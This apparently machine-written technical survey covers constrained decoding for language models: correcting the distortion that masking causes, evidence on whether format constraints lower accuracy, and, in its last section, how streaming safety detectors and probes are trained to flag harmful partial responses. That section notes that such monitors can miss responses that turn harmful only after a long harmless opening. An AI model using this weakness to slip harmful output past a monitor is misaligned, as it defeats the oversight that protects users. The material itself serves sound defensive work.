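Adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures (ASAp), from Park and colleagues, starts by giving every prefix with a valid completion a value of 1, as masking does. After each output, it goes back from the last token to the first and replaces each prefix's value with the average value of its possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. It then uses the updated values to sample later outputs.

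Suppose the first output in the five-bit example is 00000. Only one of the two equally likely tokens after 0000 was valid, so ASAp lowers the value of 0000 to 1/2. The value of 000 then becomes 1/4, 00 becomes 1/8, and 0 becomes 1/16. With these values, the second output has exactly the right distribution. But if the first output starts with 1, ASAp doesn't change the values of prefixes that start with 0, so the second output's distribution is as distorted as the first's.

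Park and colleagues prove that the estimates never fall below the true values and converge to them as the number of outputs grows, provided that the model always eventually ends its responses. The first output for a new grammar and prompt is no better than with masking. Melcer and colleagues describe a variant under the same name that generates without a mask and records invalid drafts to avoid repeating them. Its first valid output is exact, as in rejection sampling, but the variant can need almost as many drafts as rejection sampling if there are many different ways to fail.

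ASAp converges slowly in practice. Park and colleagues report that the likelihood of its outputs under the model improves over time, but Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues note that ASAp can take thousands of samples to start converging. On the SQLite scripts, 100 ASAp samples were further from the target than masked ones. In *The Parser Already Knows*, which also allowed 100 samples per grammar, ASAp did worse than masking on 11 of 14 grammars. This is probably because ASAp lowers its estimates only for prefixes it has visited. Unvisited prefixes keep an estimate of 1, which draws later samples towards branches that may be just as poor. Both comparisons come from teams with competing methods, but they agree that ASAp mostly does worse than masking at 100 samples.

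### Markov chain Monte Carlo

Markov chain Monte Carlo starts with one valid output and revises it repeatedly. In the version by Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, the software generates the first output with the mask. At each step it cuts the current output at a random position, generates a new ending with the mask, and either accepts or rejects the new version. The acceptance probability depends on how likely the model is to generate each version and how likely the procedure is to propose each version from the other. The unknown P(A) cancels out of this calculation.

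The simplest variant, Restart, always cuts at the beginning. It accepts a new output with probability W(new) / W(old), or always if that ratio exceeds 1. In the five-bit example, it always accepts a proposed move from 00000 to a string that starts with 1, but accepts the reverse move with probability 1/16. The probability of 00000 falls from 0.50 to 0.27 after one step, 0.16 after two and 0.07 after five, close to the target of 0.059.

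Every intermediate output is valid, so the software can stop at any time. The distance to the target never increases, and it approaches zero as long as the procedure sometimes cuts at the beginning, but it can shrink slowly. In the five-bit example, each step multiplies the distance by 15/32, the share of unconstrained strings that are invalid. For Restart in general, each step multiplies the distance by at most the invalid share, so if only 0.4% of unconstrained outputs are valid, the guaranteed reduction is 0.4% per step.

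The experimental results were much better than that worst case. On 15 program synthesis problems, ten steps of Restart reduced the measured divergence by a factor of about five compared with masking. The variants that cut at random positions, or mostly where the model was uncertain, reduced it by a factor of a little more than two. The measure includes an unknown constant for each problem, so these factors are not ratios of true distances, but the ranking is still informative. Ten steps require up to ten additional sequential generations.

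### Weighted particles and adaptive rejection

Sequential Monte Carlo generates many drafts, called particles, in parallel. Each particle starts with weight 1. After every masked token, it multiplies the particle's weight by α. From time to time it resamples, copying particles with high weights and dropping those with low ones. At the end, it picks one particle with probability proportional to its weight.

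If we run the five-bit example with 32 particles and half of them start with 0, then without resampling those 16 end with weight 1/16 each, for a total of 1. The other 16 keep weight 1 each, for a total of 16. The final pick is therefore 00000 with probability 1/17. Resampling after the second or third bit would shift most of the remaining computation to strings that start with 1.

Lew and colleagues introduced this approach for language models in 2023. Under standard theory, it converges as the number of particles grows. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues list it among the methods that do not guarantee convergence, which is correct for a fixed number of particles. Each particle requires one generation, although a graphics processor can run them in parallel. Melcer and colleagues warn that the estimates become inaccurate when almost every continuation soon leads to an error.

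Computing α exactly requires checking every token in the vocabulary, which is slow if each check involves, for example, running a compiler. Adaptive weighted rejection sampling (Lipkin et al., 2025) draws a token from the model and checks only that token. If it is invalid, the sampler excludes it and draws again. The accepted token has the same distribution as under a mask, so this step alone does not correct the distortion. The method also uses the rejections to estimate how much probability the mask would have removed. Sequential Monte Carlo can then use the resulting weight estimate to correct the distribution.

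### Backtracking: AdapTrack

Sequential Monte Carlo needs many drafts to correct an early mistake during generation, while AdapTrack needs only one. Whenever AdapTrack finds that some next tokens are invalid, it recalculates the value of every earlier prefix, as ASAp does, and reconsiders each token already chosen. It keeps a token with probability equal to the token's new probability divided by its old one, and otherwise replaces it with another.

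In the five-bit example, suppose the first bit is 0. AdapTrack then finds that a second bit of 1 is invalid, which lowers the probability of the initial 0 from 1/2 to 1/3, so it keeps the 0 with probability 2/3. The next three discoveries lower it to 1/5, 1/9 and 1/17. The chance that the 0 survives to the end is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/5 × 5/9 × 9/17 = 1/17

In the PyTorch case, ruling out `rank` as invalid lowers the probability of the opening `matrix` from 60% to 0.55%. AdapTrack therefore keeps `matrix` less than 1% of the time and usually moves on to `linalg`.

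Li and colleagues prove that the sequences AdapTrack explores during decoding have the correct relative probabilities, but this does not guarantee that the output as a whole has the correct probability. AdapTrack stops at the first complete output. If it reaches one quickly, it may stop before detecting that the rest of the branch is mostly invalid, which makes that output more likely than it should be.

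The extra computation was modest on short completions of function names, with 20% more model calls than masking in one setting and 60% more in another. Capping backtracking at two to eight tokens gave nearly the full benefit. Li and colleagues also drew 2,000 samples for each of 36 problems in program synthesis and sentence parsing, and 100 samples for the five-bit grammar. AdapTrack had the lowest average divergence on all four sets of problems, though on one set it was barely lower than masking.

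Melcer and colleagues had earlier used a similar rule that keeps part of a failed draft, though they do not claim it is exact. In a toy test, their method came closer to the target than masking did, but not as close as their version of ASAp. Their method can help on long texts, such as a summary of the history of artificial intelligence written without the letter A and with at most 2,000 model calls. In the sample they print, the masked model dropped letters from words and used Cyrillic lookalikes, ASAp produced only "History of Intelligence", and their method produced a readable paragraph.

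### A correction learned from the parser

SHIM, the method in *The Parser Already Knows*, does most of its computation before any request arrives. For each grammar, the model generates 1,000 outputs without a mask. The software runs them through the parser and records each token along with the states of the parser and the lexer, which groups characters into words and symbols. It labels each record by whether the finished output was valid. A small classifier then learns to predict this label, so its output estimates the value function.

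The parser and lexer states complement each other. In one of the grammars, an expression can begin with `(bvand`. When the model has written only `(bv`, the parser has not moved past the parenthesis, but the lexer has already narrowed the operator to `bvand`, `bvlshr` or `bvor`.

During generation, SHIM adds the logarithm of the estimate to the logit of each allowed token. The mask still guarantees validity, but SHIM does not guarantee the correct output distribution. Two prefixes can have the same parser and lexer states even though the model would continue them very differently. When valid outputs are rare, there may also be too few valid examples for training. At the 0.4% rate of the SQLite scripts, 1,000 outputs would contain about four.

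With Mistral 7B, a simple logistic regression matched or beat masking on 12 of 14 grammars for formulas about bits, measured by divergence from the target distribution. It took 2.5 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. It was probably faster than masking because it avoided openings that force long endings. Results on four database queries were mixed, with masking closest to the target on one.

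*GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model with reinforcement learning while the mask is active. It rewards complete outputs, so the model can learn to avoid openings that lead to poor results under the mask. The training aims to increase reward rather than to match the original model's conditional distribution.

The main trade-offs between the sampling methods are as follows:

| Method | Distribution of the output | Computation |
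|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | Exact | 1 / P(A) drafts on average |
| ASAp | First output as with masking; exact in the limit | Can take thousands of outputs to start converging |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | Never gets further from the target; exact in the limit | One full or partial generation per step |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | Approximate; exact as the number of particles grows | One generation per particle, in parallel |
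| AdapTrack | Correct ratios among explored sequences | 20% to 60% more model calls on short completions |
| SHIM | No guarantee | 1,000 outputs per grammar in advance, then at most 25% slower than masking on average |

### Does a closer distribution give better answers?

The target distribution keeps the model's relative probabilities for valid outputs. Sampling from it should help when a good answer is among the model's most probable valid outputs but the mask leads decoding away from it. If the most probable valid output is wrong, an exact sampler will return it just as reliably.

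Li and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because they measured correct answers. In their first test, the model had to call one of 419 TensorFlow functions that got longer names in version 2. The second test used 1,000 files from GitHub that call such functions. HumanEval and MBPP are general programming benchmarks, translated here into TypeScript and run with a mask that enforces correct types. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the first attempt with greedy decoding.

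| Task | Model | No constraint | Masking | AdapTrack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved TensorFlow functions | Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 7.2 | 18.4 | 54.9 |
| Real GitHub files | Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 21.7 | 35.6 | 49.3 |
| HumanEval | Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 65.4 | 64.2 | 69.2 |
| MBPP | Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 66.9 | 66.7 | 70.8 |
| MBPP | StarCoder2 7B | 56.7 | 52.1 | 54.4 |

The correction makes a large difference on the first two tasks, which favour it most because the model's first choice is often forbidden and the correct alternative starts with different tokens. On ordinary programming problems, it improves on masking by a few percentage points. StarCoder2 did best on MBPP without any constraint. Li and colleagues attribute this to the type checker, which rejects some correct programs, an error that correcting the distribution cannot fix.

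Ye and colleagues report better results than plain masking on all 20 of their datasets. Their tasks include finding documents and identifying the people or places a text mentions, where the output must be one of several million names. Here, too, many valid outputs begin the same way as more probable invalid ones.

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues tested their samples in fuzzing, which looks for bugs by running a program on large numbers of generated inputs. They gave a fuzzer 100 starting inputs from each method and measured how much of SQLite's code it reached in an hour. It covered 28.3% of branches with masking, 29.9% with ASAp and 33.7% with the best version of Markov chain Monte Carlo. Among the three Markov chain Monte Carlo versions, those closer to the target distribution covered fewer branches. The differences were small, but fuzzing benefits from varied inputs, and the model's own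 distribution is not necessarily the most varied one.

*The Parser Already Knows* measured divergence and speed but not whether the formulas or queries were correct, so its results cannot settle the question. The evidence supports a correction where valid outputs are rare and the mask often blocks the model's first choice late in generation. It does not support measuring KL divergence instead of testing the answers.

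### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and predict a token for every blank at once, instead of writing from left to right. They then keep some of these tokens, turn the others back into blanks, and repeat. Ordinary masking does not work for these models, because whether a token is valid depends on other tokens that the model is choosing at the same time. For example, if the output must be a number, both `1.` and `.1` are valid, but combining the first character of `.1` with the second character of `1.` gives `..`, which is not a number.

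Dang and Ermon (2026), in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, present an exact sampling algorithm for such models. It relies on a particular assumption: within one denoising step, the model predicts each position independently, so the probabilities at one position do not depend on the tokens drawn at the others. The algorithm can then compute the value of every automaton state by working backwards from the last position:

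value of state s at position i = Σ pᵢ(v) × value at position i + 1 of the state reached from s by token v

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and pᵢ(v) is the model's probability for token v at position i. After the last position, accepting states have value 1 and all others 0. The algorithm then samples tokens using these values, as in the conditioning identity. The five-bit example satisfies the assumption because its bits are independent, and the calculation gives 1/16 after a 0 and 1 after a 1. The calculation would fail for an ordinary left-to-right model, since each chosen token changes all the later probabilities.

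The result is exact only for a single denoising step. The next step makes new predictions based on the tokens the model has kept, and the values do not account for this change. Dang and Ermon call exact sampling from the complete constrained model intractable. The automaton must also be deterministic, with one possible next state for each token. With a nondeterministic automaton, the algorithm favours strings that the automaton can accept in several ways. Dang and Ermon accepted this bias for database queries because an equivalent deterministic automaton would have been too large.

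With Dream-7B, the method raised accuracy on JSON function calls from 63.9% to 71.5% under greedy decoding, and from 22.3% to 69.0% with random sampling. A version that processes the two halves of the sequence in parallel, and then the halves of each half, added only 4% to the running time. On a task of reaching a target number by arithmetic, accuracy rose from 53.6% to 100%, but the automaton for that task required correct arithmetic and the right result. On school mathematics problems, where the automaton controlled only how symbolic expressions appeared, accuracy under greedy decoding hardly changed.

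These comparisons are with unconstrained generation, so most of the gain may come from validity alone. Another test partly separates the two effects. After each step, the model must decide which tokens to keep, using either its original probabilities or ones that take the constraint into account. On one dataset of function calls, using the constrained probabilities raised Dream's accuracy from 68.4% to 76.4% in Python format but lowered it slightly in JSON, from 77.5% to 76.6%.

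## How format constraints affect the correctness of answers

Since 2024, researchers have disagreed about whether a required format makes a model's answers less accurate. Geng and colleagues found no loss of accuracy on the three reasoning tasks in JSONSchemaBench, while losses in other tests have exceeded 30 percentage points. Much of the disagreement arises because the tests compare different things.

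Switching from free text to enforced JSON changes both the prompt, which now asks for JSON, and the decoder, which now masks invalid tokens. A test that compares only these two conditions cannot separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the mask. Separating them requires a third condition, requested JSON, which uses the same prompt without the mask. The effect of the prompt is the difference between free text and requested JSON, and the effect of the mask is the difference between requested and enforced JSON.

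### The 2024 study and its critics

The dispute began when Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) published *Let Me Speak Freely?* They tested five models on three reasoning tasks: GSM8K (school mathematics problems), Last Letter (joining the last letters of four names) and Shuffled Objects (tracking who holds what after a series of swaps). They compared free text, JSON requested in the prompt, and JSON mode, a provider setting that ensures valid JSON but not a particular schema. Claude 3 Haiku then extracted the final answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the models.

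| Model | GSM8K: free text | GSM8K: requested JSON | GSM8K: JSON mode | Last Letter: free text | Last Letter: requested JSON | Last Letter: JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6 | 49.3 | 29.9 | 56.7 | 25.2 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 | 65.4 | 77.0 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.7 | 48.9 | 65.4 | 70.1 | 28.0 | 7.6 |

Tam and colleagues concluded that stricter formats generally reduce reasoning ability more, but not all of their results fit that pattern. On GSM8K, Gemini's accuracy did not fall when the prompt merely asked for JSON, and Llama did better with the stricter JSON mode than when the prompt asked for JSON. On classification tasks, JSON mode often helped. It raised Gemini's accuracy at choosing among 49 diseases from 41.6% to 84.9%.

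In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt replied on behalf of .txt, the company that makes Outlines. He found that the JSON-mode prompt given to Llama for Last Letter included the instruction "You must use the tool" but did not describe a tool, mention JSON or give the schema. The free-text prompt fully explained its format, so the two conditions differed in their instructions as well as their decoding. Kurt also objected to using a second model to extract answers. On one set of recorded free-text responses, measured accuracy was 35% when answers were extracted with a strict text pattern, 57% with Claude, and 61% with a few more flexible patterns.

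Kurt then gave Llama 3 8B a prompt that showed the JSON format, and ran it with and without a mask. With the mask, accuracy rose from 73% to 77% on Last Letter, from 77% to 78% on GSM8K and from 41% to 44% on Shuffled Objects. This comparison isolates the effect of the mask, but the gains are small. Last Letter has 150 questions, so the four-point gain there amounts to six answers, and the mask allowed only answers of four capital letters, which automatically rules out some mistakes. Because both runs asked for JSON, comparing them can't show whether asking for JSON lowers accuracy.

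Castillo (2024), in *Structured Outputs Can Hurt the Performance of LLMs*, repeated the test with plain-text prompts for the free-text condition. Llama still lost almost no accuracy. GPT-4o-mini did about equally well in both formats on GSM8K and Last Letter, but on Shuffled Objects an enforced schema lowered its accuracy from 95.1% to 89.8%, and from 92.7% to 65.9% when the prompt included three worked examples. With those examples, accuracy fell about as much under function calling and JSON mode, which did not enforce the schema, so the mask was probably not the main cause.

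### Separating the prompt from the mask

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) compared accuracy with no required format, with a requested format, and with a format enforced by a mask. They tested six open-weight models on competition mathematics, graduate science questions and logic puzzles, with answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. Requesting a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and adding the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 already showed it without the mask. Masking sometimes had a larger effect than the average. On mathematics, Qwen3 32B lost 6.8 points with requested JSON and 12.7 with enforced JSON.

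The scoring method also matters, because Lee and colleagues gave credit for correct answers in malformed outputs. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove that masking cannot reduce accuracy if only valid outputs earn credit, the prompt and the preceding reasoning stay the same, and the constraint permits the correct answer. Masking changes a valid output's probability from P(y) to P(y) / W(y), and W(y) is at most 1, so masking never makes a valid output less likely.

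Suppose that without a mask, 50% of outputs are correct and valid, 20% are correct but malformed, and 30% are wrong. With a mask, all outputs are valid and 60% are correct. The mask then raises measured accuracy from 50% to 60% if only valid outputs are accepted, but lowers it from 70% to 60% if malformed ones are accepted too. Lee and colleagues' averages follow this pattern. The mask raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, while accuracy under their lenient scoring fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. A program that cannot read malformed output would probably have received more correct answers with the mask.

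Nguyen and colleagues also tested eleven open models with up to 32 billion parameters. With the same prompts, enforcing a format was at least as accurate as only requesting it. The largest gains, up to 17.4 points, came from constraints that also specified properties of a possible answer, such as its type or length. Their scoring counts a correct answer as wrong if the program cannot extract it, which favours enforcement. Their proof does not cover constraints on the reasoning itself. Such a constraint may exclude the steps that would have led to the right answer, so accuracy can rise or fall.

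### Base models, instruction-tuned models and small models

A base model is trained only to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model is trained further to follow requests. In *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, Schall and de Melo (2025) compared free text with enforced JSON on five base models and six instruction-tuned ones, all with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They conclude that base models often score higher with constraints, while instruction-tuned models frequently score lower on tasks where they have to write an answer. On SQuAD, which asks questions about a passage, the base version of Llama 3 8B rose from 42.5% to 59.6%, while the instruction-tuned version fell from 75.1% to 72.7%.

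Counting the models in their results gives a less tidy picture:

| Test | Base models that gained | Instruction-tuned models that gained |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2 of 5 | 0 of 6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 2 of 5 | 0 of 6 |
| FActScore (accuracy of short biographies) | 3 of 5 | 5 of 6 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) | 2 of 5 | 0 of 6 |

Instruction-tuned models consistently scored lower with constrained decoding on SQuAD and IFEval, but most of them scored higher on FActScore, which is also a writing task. The constrained biographies were usually shorter, which gave them fewer chances to include a false claim. SQuAD's scoring instead favours longer free text, because it accepts any response that contains the correct phrase. On tasks with training data, Schall and de Melo chose the best prompt separately for each decoder. This is fair to both conditions, but the results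 combine the effects of prompt and mask.

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, tested three models with fewer than 3 billion parameters on simple arithmetic, logic and similar tasks. Enforcing a schema that contained only an answer field raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. Much of that loss consisted of correct answers in JSON that a program could not have used anyway, so the share of outputs that were both correct and usable fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%.

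The kind of failure changed much more. Outputs that satisfied the schema but contained a wrong answer rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. A program can detect malformed JSON and try again, but it will act on a valid object with a wrong value. The effect varied by model. SmolLM2 1.7B became more accurate with the schema because it had been poor at writing JSON without it.

Ray's most striking result comes from a calendar task with Qwen2.5 1.5B. The model produced the right entry 91.5% of the time when JSON was requested and 48.0% when it was enforced, although all outputs were valid in both conditions. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

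A correct mask alone cannot explain this drop, because the outputs were already valid without the mask, and a mask that permits every token of an output cannot make that output less likely. The engine may have required a particular field order or spacing that the validity check ignored. The prompts may also have differed, since the template Ray prints does not list the field names, yet every requested-JSON output used the correct names. Ray attributes such results to the whole serving system, including the engine and its version, and not to the model alone. A developer would still be right to run this comparison before deployment, because users receive the output of the whole system.

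### Results on stronger models

Lee and colleagues also tested four commercial models. GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points on average when the prompt requested a format. The three newer models, GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, gained between 1.2 and 2.5 points. Enforcing JSON did not reduce the average accuracy of Claude or Grok.

*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) reports a much worse result for the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Fan compared three prompts on the hardest problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics: a short request to think step by step, a detailed request in prose, and an equally detailed request for JSON. Both detailed prompts asked for the known values, the approach, and a check of each step. Fan did not use a mask in this test, so the differences come from the prompts.

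| Model | Short prompt | Detailed prose | Detailed JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

Haiku's loss was largely due to truncation. Its long JSON responses hit the output limit before reaching an answer. Lee and colleagues used much simpler formats, with one field for reasoning and one for the answer, which probably explains why Haiku lost nothing there. Truncation does not explain GPT-4o-mini's loss, which remained at 28 points after Fan raised the limit fourfold and no responses were cut off.

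Fan argues that formatting competes with reasoning for a model's limited capacity, so a model loses accuracy only when a task is near its limit. But Sonnet and Haiku were almost equally accurate with the short prompt, and only Haiku lost accuracy with JSON, so accuracy on a task does not show how much capacity a model has to spare. On AIME, a harder mathematics competition, Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0%, a net loss of seven problems out of 133. This is Fan's best evidence that strong models can also lose accuracy.

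The large losses on small models therefore do not generally carry over to stronger models. Format constraints can still make a strong model do worse when the schema is long, the output limit is tight or the task is very difficult.

### Room to reason and the order of fields

A model that writes out intermediate steps can use them to compute its answer. A schema with only an answer field removes this option unless the model reasons before it starts the formatted output. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model restricted to a finite set of outputs, with no reasoning tokens, can solve only problems in TC⁰, a limited class that circuits of fixed depth can compute.

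In Fan's test of function calling, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on hard mathematics fell from 60% to 10% when it was forced to submit its answer through a function call. It then usually wrote only the arguments of the call. When the call was optional, the model rarely used it and scored 57%.

An error caused by a difference in prompts is easy to mistake for an effect of the mask. In *Structured Outputs Create False Confidence*, Lijin gave GPT-5.2 a receipt for 0.46 units of bananas. The model reported the right quantity in free text but reported 1 through OpenAI's Structured Outputs. However, the schema allowed 0.46, and his code asked the model to explain its reasoning only in the free-text version.

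Even a schema with a reasoning field can prevent useful reasoning if the fields are in the wrong order. Suppose that someone earns $10 an hour for 40 hours and 1.2 times as much for overtime, and the question is what they earn for 45 hours. A schema with two fields allows this output:

```json
{"reasoning": "40 × 10 = 400; 5 × 12 = 60; 400 + 60 = 460", "answer": 460}
```

When the model reaches the answer field, the prefix already contains the total, so the model only has to copy it. Now put the answer field first:

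```json
{"answer": 460, "reasoning": "40 × 10 = 400; 5 × 12 = 60; 400 + 60 = 460"}
```

The receiving program reads the same data, but the model has to produce 460 before writing any steps. If it writes 450 instead, the reasoning that follows cannot change that answer. The model may then work out 460 correctly and contradict its answer, or invent steps that lead to 450. A mask allows all these outputs, because any whole number is valid in the answer field.

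In Tam and colleagues' test, every JSON-mode response from GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Last Letter task put the answer before the reasoning, which helps to explain the model's score of 1.8%. JSON mode did not fix the order of the fields, but a grammar can require the reasoning field to come first.

A reasoning field does not always help, even when it comes before the answer. When Schall and de Melo added such a field on SQuAD, all eleven models became less accurate, and Phi-3's accuracy fell from 63.2% to 36.8%. SQuAD questions often need little reasoning. The standard limit in these tests was also 64 tokens, and if it applied here, many responses may have ended before they reached the answer.

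### Improbable tokens and unfamiliar formats

A mask can also reduce accuracy by forcing the model to choose tokens to which it assigns low probability, which distorts the distribution of outputs. Schall and de Melo tested for this effect on questions that a model answered correctly in free text but incorrectly in JSON. The model gave its first answer token a lower probability in JSON than in free text. This is consistent with harm from the mask, but the choice of questions could also explain it, because all the JSON answers were wrong and models tend to be less confident when they are wrong.

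A different test shows more clearly that the prompt has to prepare the model for the format. When Schall and de Melo enforced JSON but used a prompt written for plain text, the base version of Mistral 7B had an accuracy of 4.6%, compared with 71.5% when the prompt also asked for JSON. The instruction-tuned version fell only from 73.7% to 70.9%. Adding worked examples to the prompt also helped constrained generation more than free text.

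Models may also be less familiar with some formats than with others. GPT-5.4 nano handled enforced JSON well, but enforcing XML lowered its accuracy on mathematics by 59 points. It filled the answer field with placeholders, such as a promise to solve the problem, instead of calculating. The older GPT-5 nano did not have this problem with the same XML prompt and grammar. Lee and colleagues suggest that OpenAI trained the newer model for structured output mainly in JSON.

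Inside a JSON string, the model must put a backslash before every quotation mark and write line breaks as special codes. Lijin argues that this makes a reasoning field harder to write than ordinary text, especially if the reasoning includes code.

### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

The most effective remedy is to let the model reason freely and apply the format only to the result. Both steps can happen in one response or in two separate calls. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in tests of this approach. Fan's free-text scores differ slightly from those above because he ran this test separately.

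| Source | Model and task | Format from the start | Reasoning first | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan | Claude Haiku 4.5, hard mathematics | 54.3 | 82.0 | 89.0 |
| Fan | GPT-4o-mini, hard mathematics | 37.4 | 56.7 | 59.6 |
| *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* | 1-billion-parameter model, GSM8K | 15.2 | 39.0 | not given |
| *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* | 1.5-billion-parameter model, GSM8K | 49.4 | 73.9 | not given |
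| Ray | Four small models, five simple tasks | 26.8 | 40.7 | not given |

In the GSM8K tests, the model first writes an unconstrained draft, then generates the final answer under a mask with the draft in its prompt. The draft makes the valid tokens more probable, so the mask has less to correct. It also lets the model reason before answering, and the results do not show how much of the gain comes from each effect. Ray's figures come from only 20 examples per task for each model.

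Formatting can be left to a second pass. The first call asks only for an answer in free text, and the second converts that answer to the required format. On the open-weight models Lee and colleagues tested, this raised accuracy by an average of 6.8 points over formatting in one pass. It significantly improved 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format and worsened two. Two passes use roughly twice as many tokens as one, and the conversion can introduce errors, as Tam and colleagues saw with Llama 3 8B.

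A mask helps in the second pass because the answer already exists. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on Last Letter by having a second model extract the answer from the same free-text reasoning with and without a mask. Six models had written the reasoning, and the mask improved accuracy for all of them, by 2.8 to 5.8 points.

Models with a thinking mode can reason before the visible response begins, so one call is enough. In Lee and colleagues' tests, turning this mode on raised the accuracy of formatted answers by 9.2 points on average, though it significantly worsened 11 of the 72 combinations. Part of the gain probably comes from thinking itself, which also helps free-text answers. But with thinking on for both, no model's accuracy averaged across formats was more than three points below its free-text accuracy on any of the three reasoning tasks.

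*CRANE* switches the mask on and off within a single response. The model generates without constraints until it writes an opening marker, such as `<<`. The software then enforces the grammar until the model writes the closing marker, `>>`. In a mathematical solution, the model can therefore explain a step in ordinary language, write a formula that follows the grammar, and continue explaining. If the model never writes the opening marker, the mask never applies, and the receiving program may find no valid formula in the response.

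## Building a detector that can judge unfinished text

A developer has to train a detector on labelled examples to catch faults that no grammar defines, such as insults, invented facts or dangerous advice. Most available examples are complete responses with one label each, but the detector has to score responses that the model is still writing.

### Why complete responses are not enough

Suppose two replies to a customer begin with the same twenty polite tokens, then one turns insulting and the other stays polite. A classifier trained on complete replies can learn to recognise the insult, but its training doesn't determine how it scores the first twenty tokens on their own.

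An obvious fix, training on every prefix with the label of its complete reply, causes trouble for a reason that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The polite opening appears once with label 1 (bad) and once with label 0 (good). The standard training loss, binary cross-entropy (BCE), is −ln(p) for label 1 and −ln(1 − p) for label 0, where p is the detector's score. The total loss for the two copies is lowest at p = 0.5, so the detector learns to give an entirely polite opening that score.

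The score of 0.5 is correct for this pair as a forecast of how the reply will end, which is what reweighting needs. It equals one minus the value function, and Yang and Klein trained their classifier to make this kind of prediction. Stopping usually requires a judgement of what the reply already contains. For that purpose, 0.5 is far too high, and a system that stops at that threshold would cut off the polite reply.

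Even the forecast is valid only for the mix of replies in the training data. If the model in use continues one in a thousand such openings with an insult, the forecast should be 0.001.

Ordinary test data can hide these problems. According to Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), most unsafe responses in existing datasets become harmful near the start. A detector can therefore do well on these datasets by reacting to the user's question or the first few words, and then fail on a response that becomes harmful only after a long harmless introduction.

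### Signals a detector can use

An exact checker, such as a parser or a type checker, is the best choice wherever a rule exists because it applies the rule without error, whereas all other signals are estimates.

A separate text classifier needs only the text the user sees, so it works with any model, including one behind a commercial service. However, a second model has to process every token. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-Stream is an example. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes it as a Qwen3 language model with small classification layers on top, which label each arriving token as safe, controversial or unsafe.

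Reading the model's own next-token probabilities takes almost no extra computation. Their entropy, −Σ p(v) ln p(v), is high when many tokens are plausible. In the museum example it is 1.17, compared with 1.39 for four equally likely tokens. High entropy can indicate an invented fact, but it also occurs when the model has several ways to phrase a true one. Semantic entropy avoids this problem by sampling several continuations, grouping those with the same meaning, and computing the entropy over the groups, which takes much more computation. Neither kind of entropy helps detect insults, because a model can assign them high probability.

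A probe reads the model's internal activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained a linear classifier on each layer of a network to measure how well a linear boundary separates the classes there. For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here h is the list of activations at the current token, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The model has already computed h, so the probe only has to compute a weighted sum. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. However, a probe needs access to the model's activations, and a developer normally has to train a new one for each model.

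Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 to detect harmful exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It was almost as good as a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the probe's and classifier's scores worked better than using either alone, because their errors overlapped less than those of two text classifiers. The team chose the weights for the average using the test data, which makes the result somewhat optimistic, though equal weights did almost as well.

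### Labels from sampled continuations

A detector that scores every token ideally needs a training label for every token. The Qwen3Guard team derived such labels from complete responses already marked unsafe or controversial. For each token in a response, several language models repeatedly continued the text up to and including that token. If a classifier for complete responses labeled at least 85% of the results unsafe or controversial, the token became a candidate for the point where the original response became unsafe or controversial. The team chose 85% because that threshold agreed well with human annotators in pilot tests.

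This share estimates how likely the response is to end badly, and it can be high before anything bad has appeared. If a message provokes insults from almost any model, 90% of the continuations of "Well," may be insulting. So a large language model also judged each candidate prefix, with instructions to consider only the existing text. The first token that both tests marked as unsafe became the boundary. Tokens from there on received the label of the whole response, and all earlier tokens were labeled safe.

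The training loss for risk is then a plain average over the T tokens of the response:

loss = (1/T) Σ BCE(yₜ, pₜ)

This is the two-label form of the loss, where yₜ is the label of token t and pₜ is its score. Qwen3Guard-Stream uses the three-label form and adds a second loss for the category of harm.

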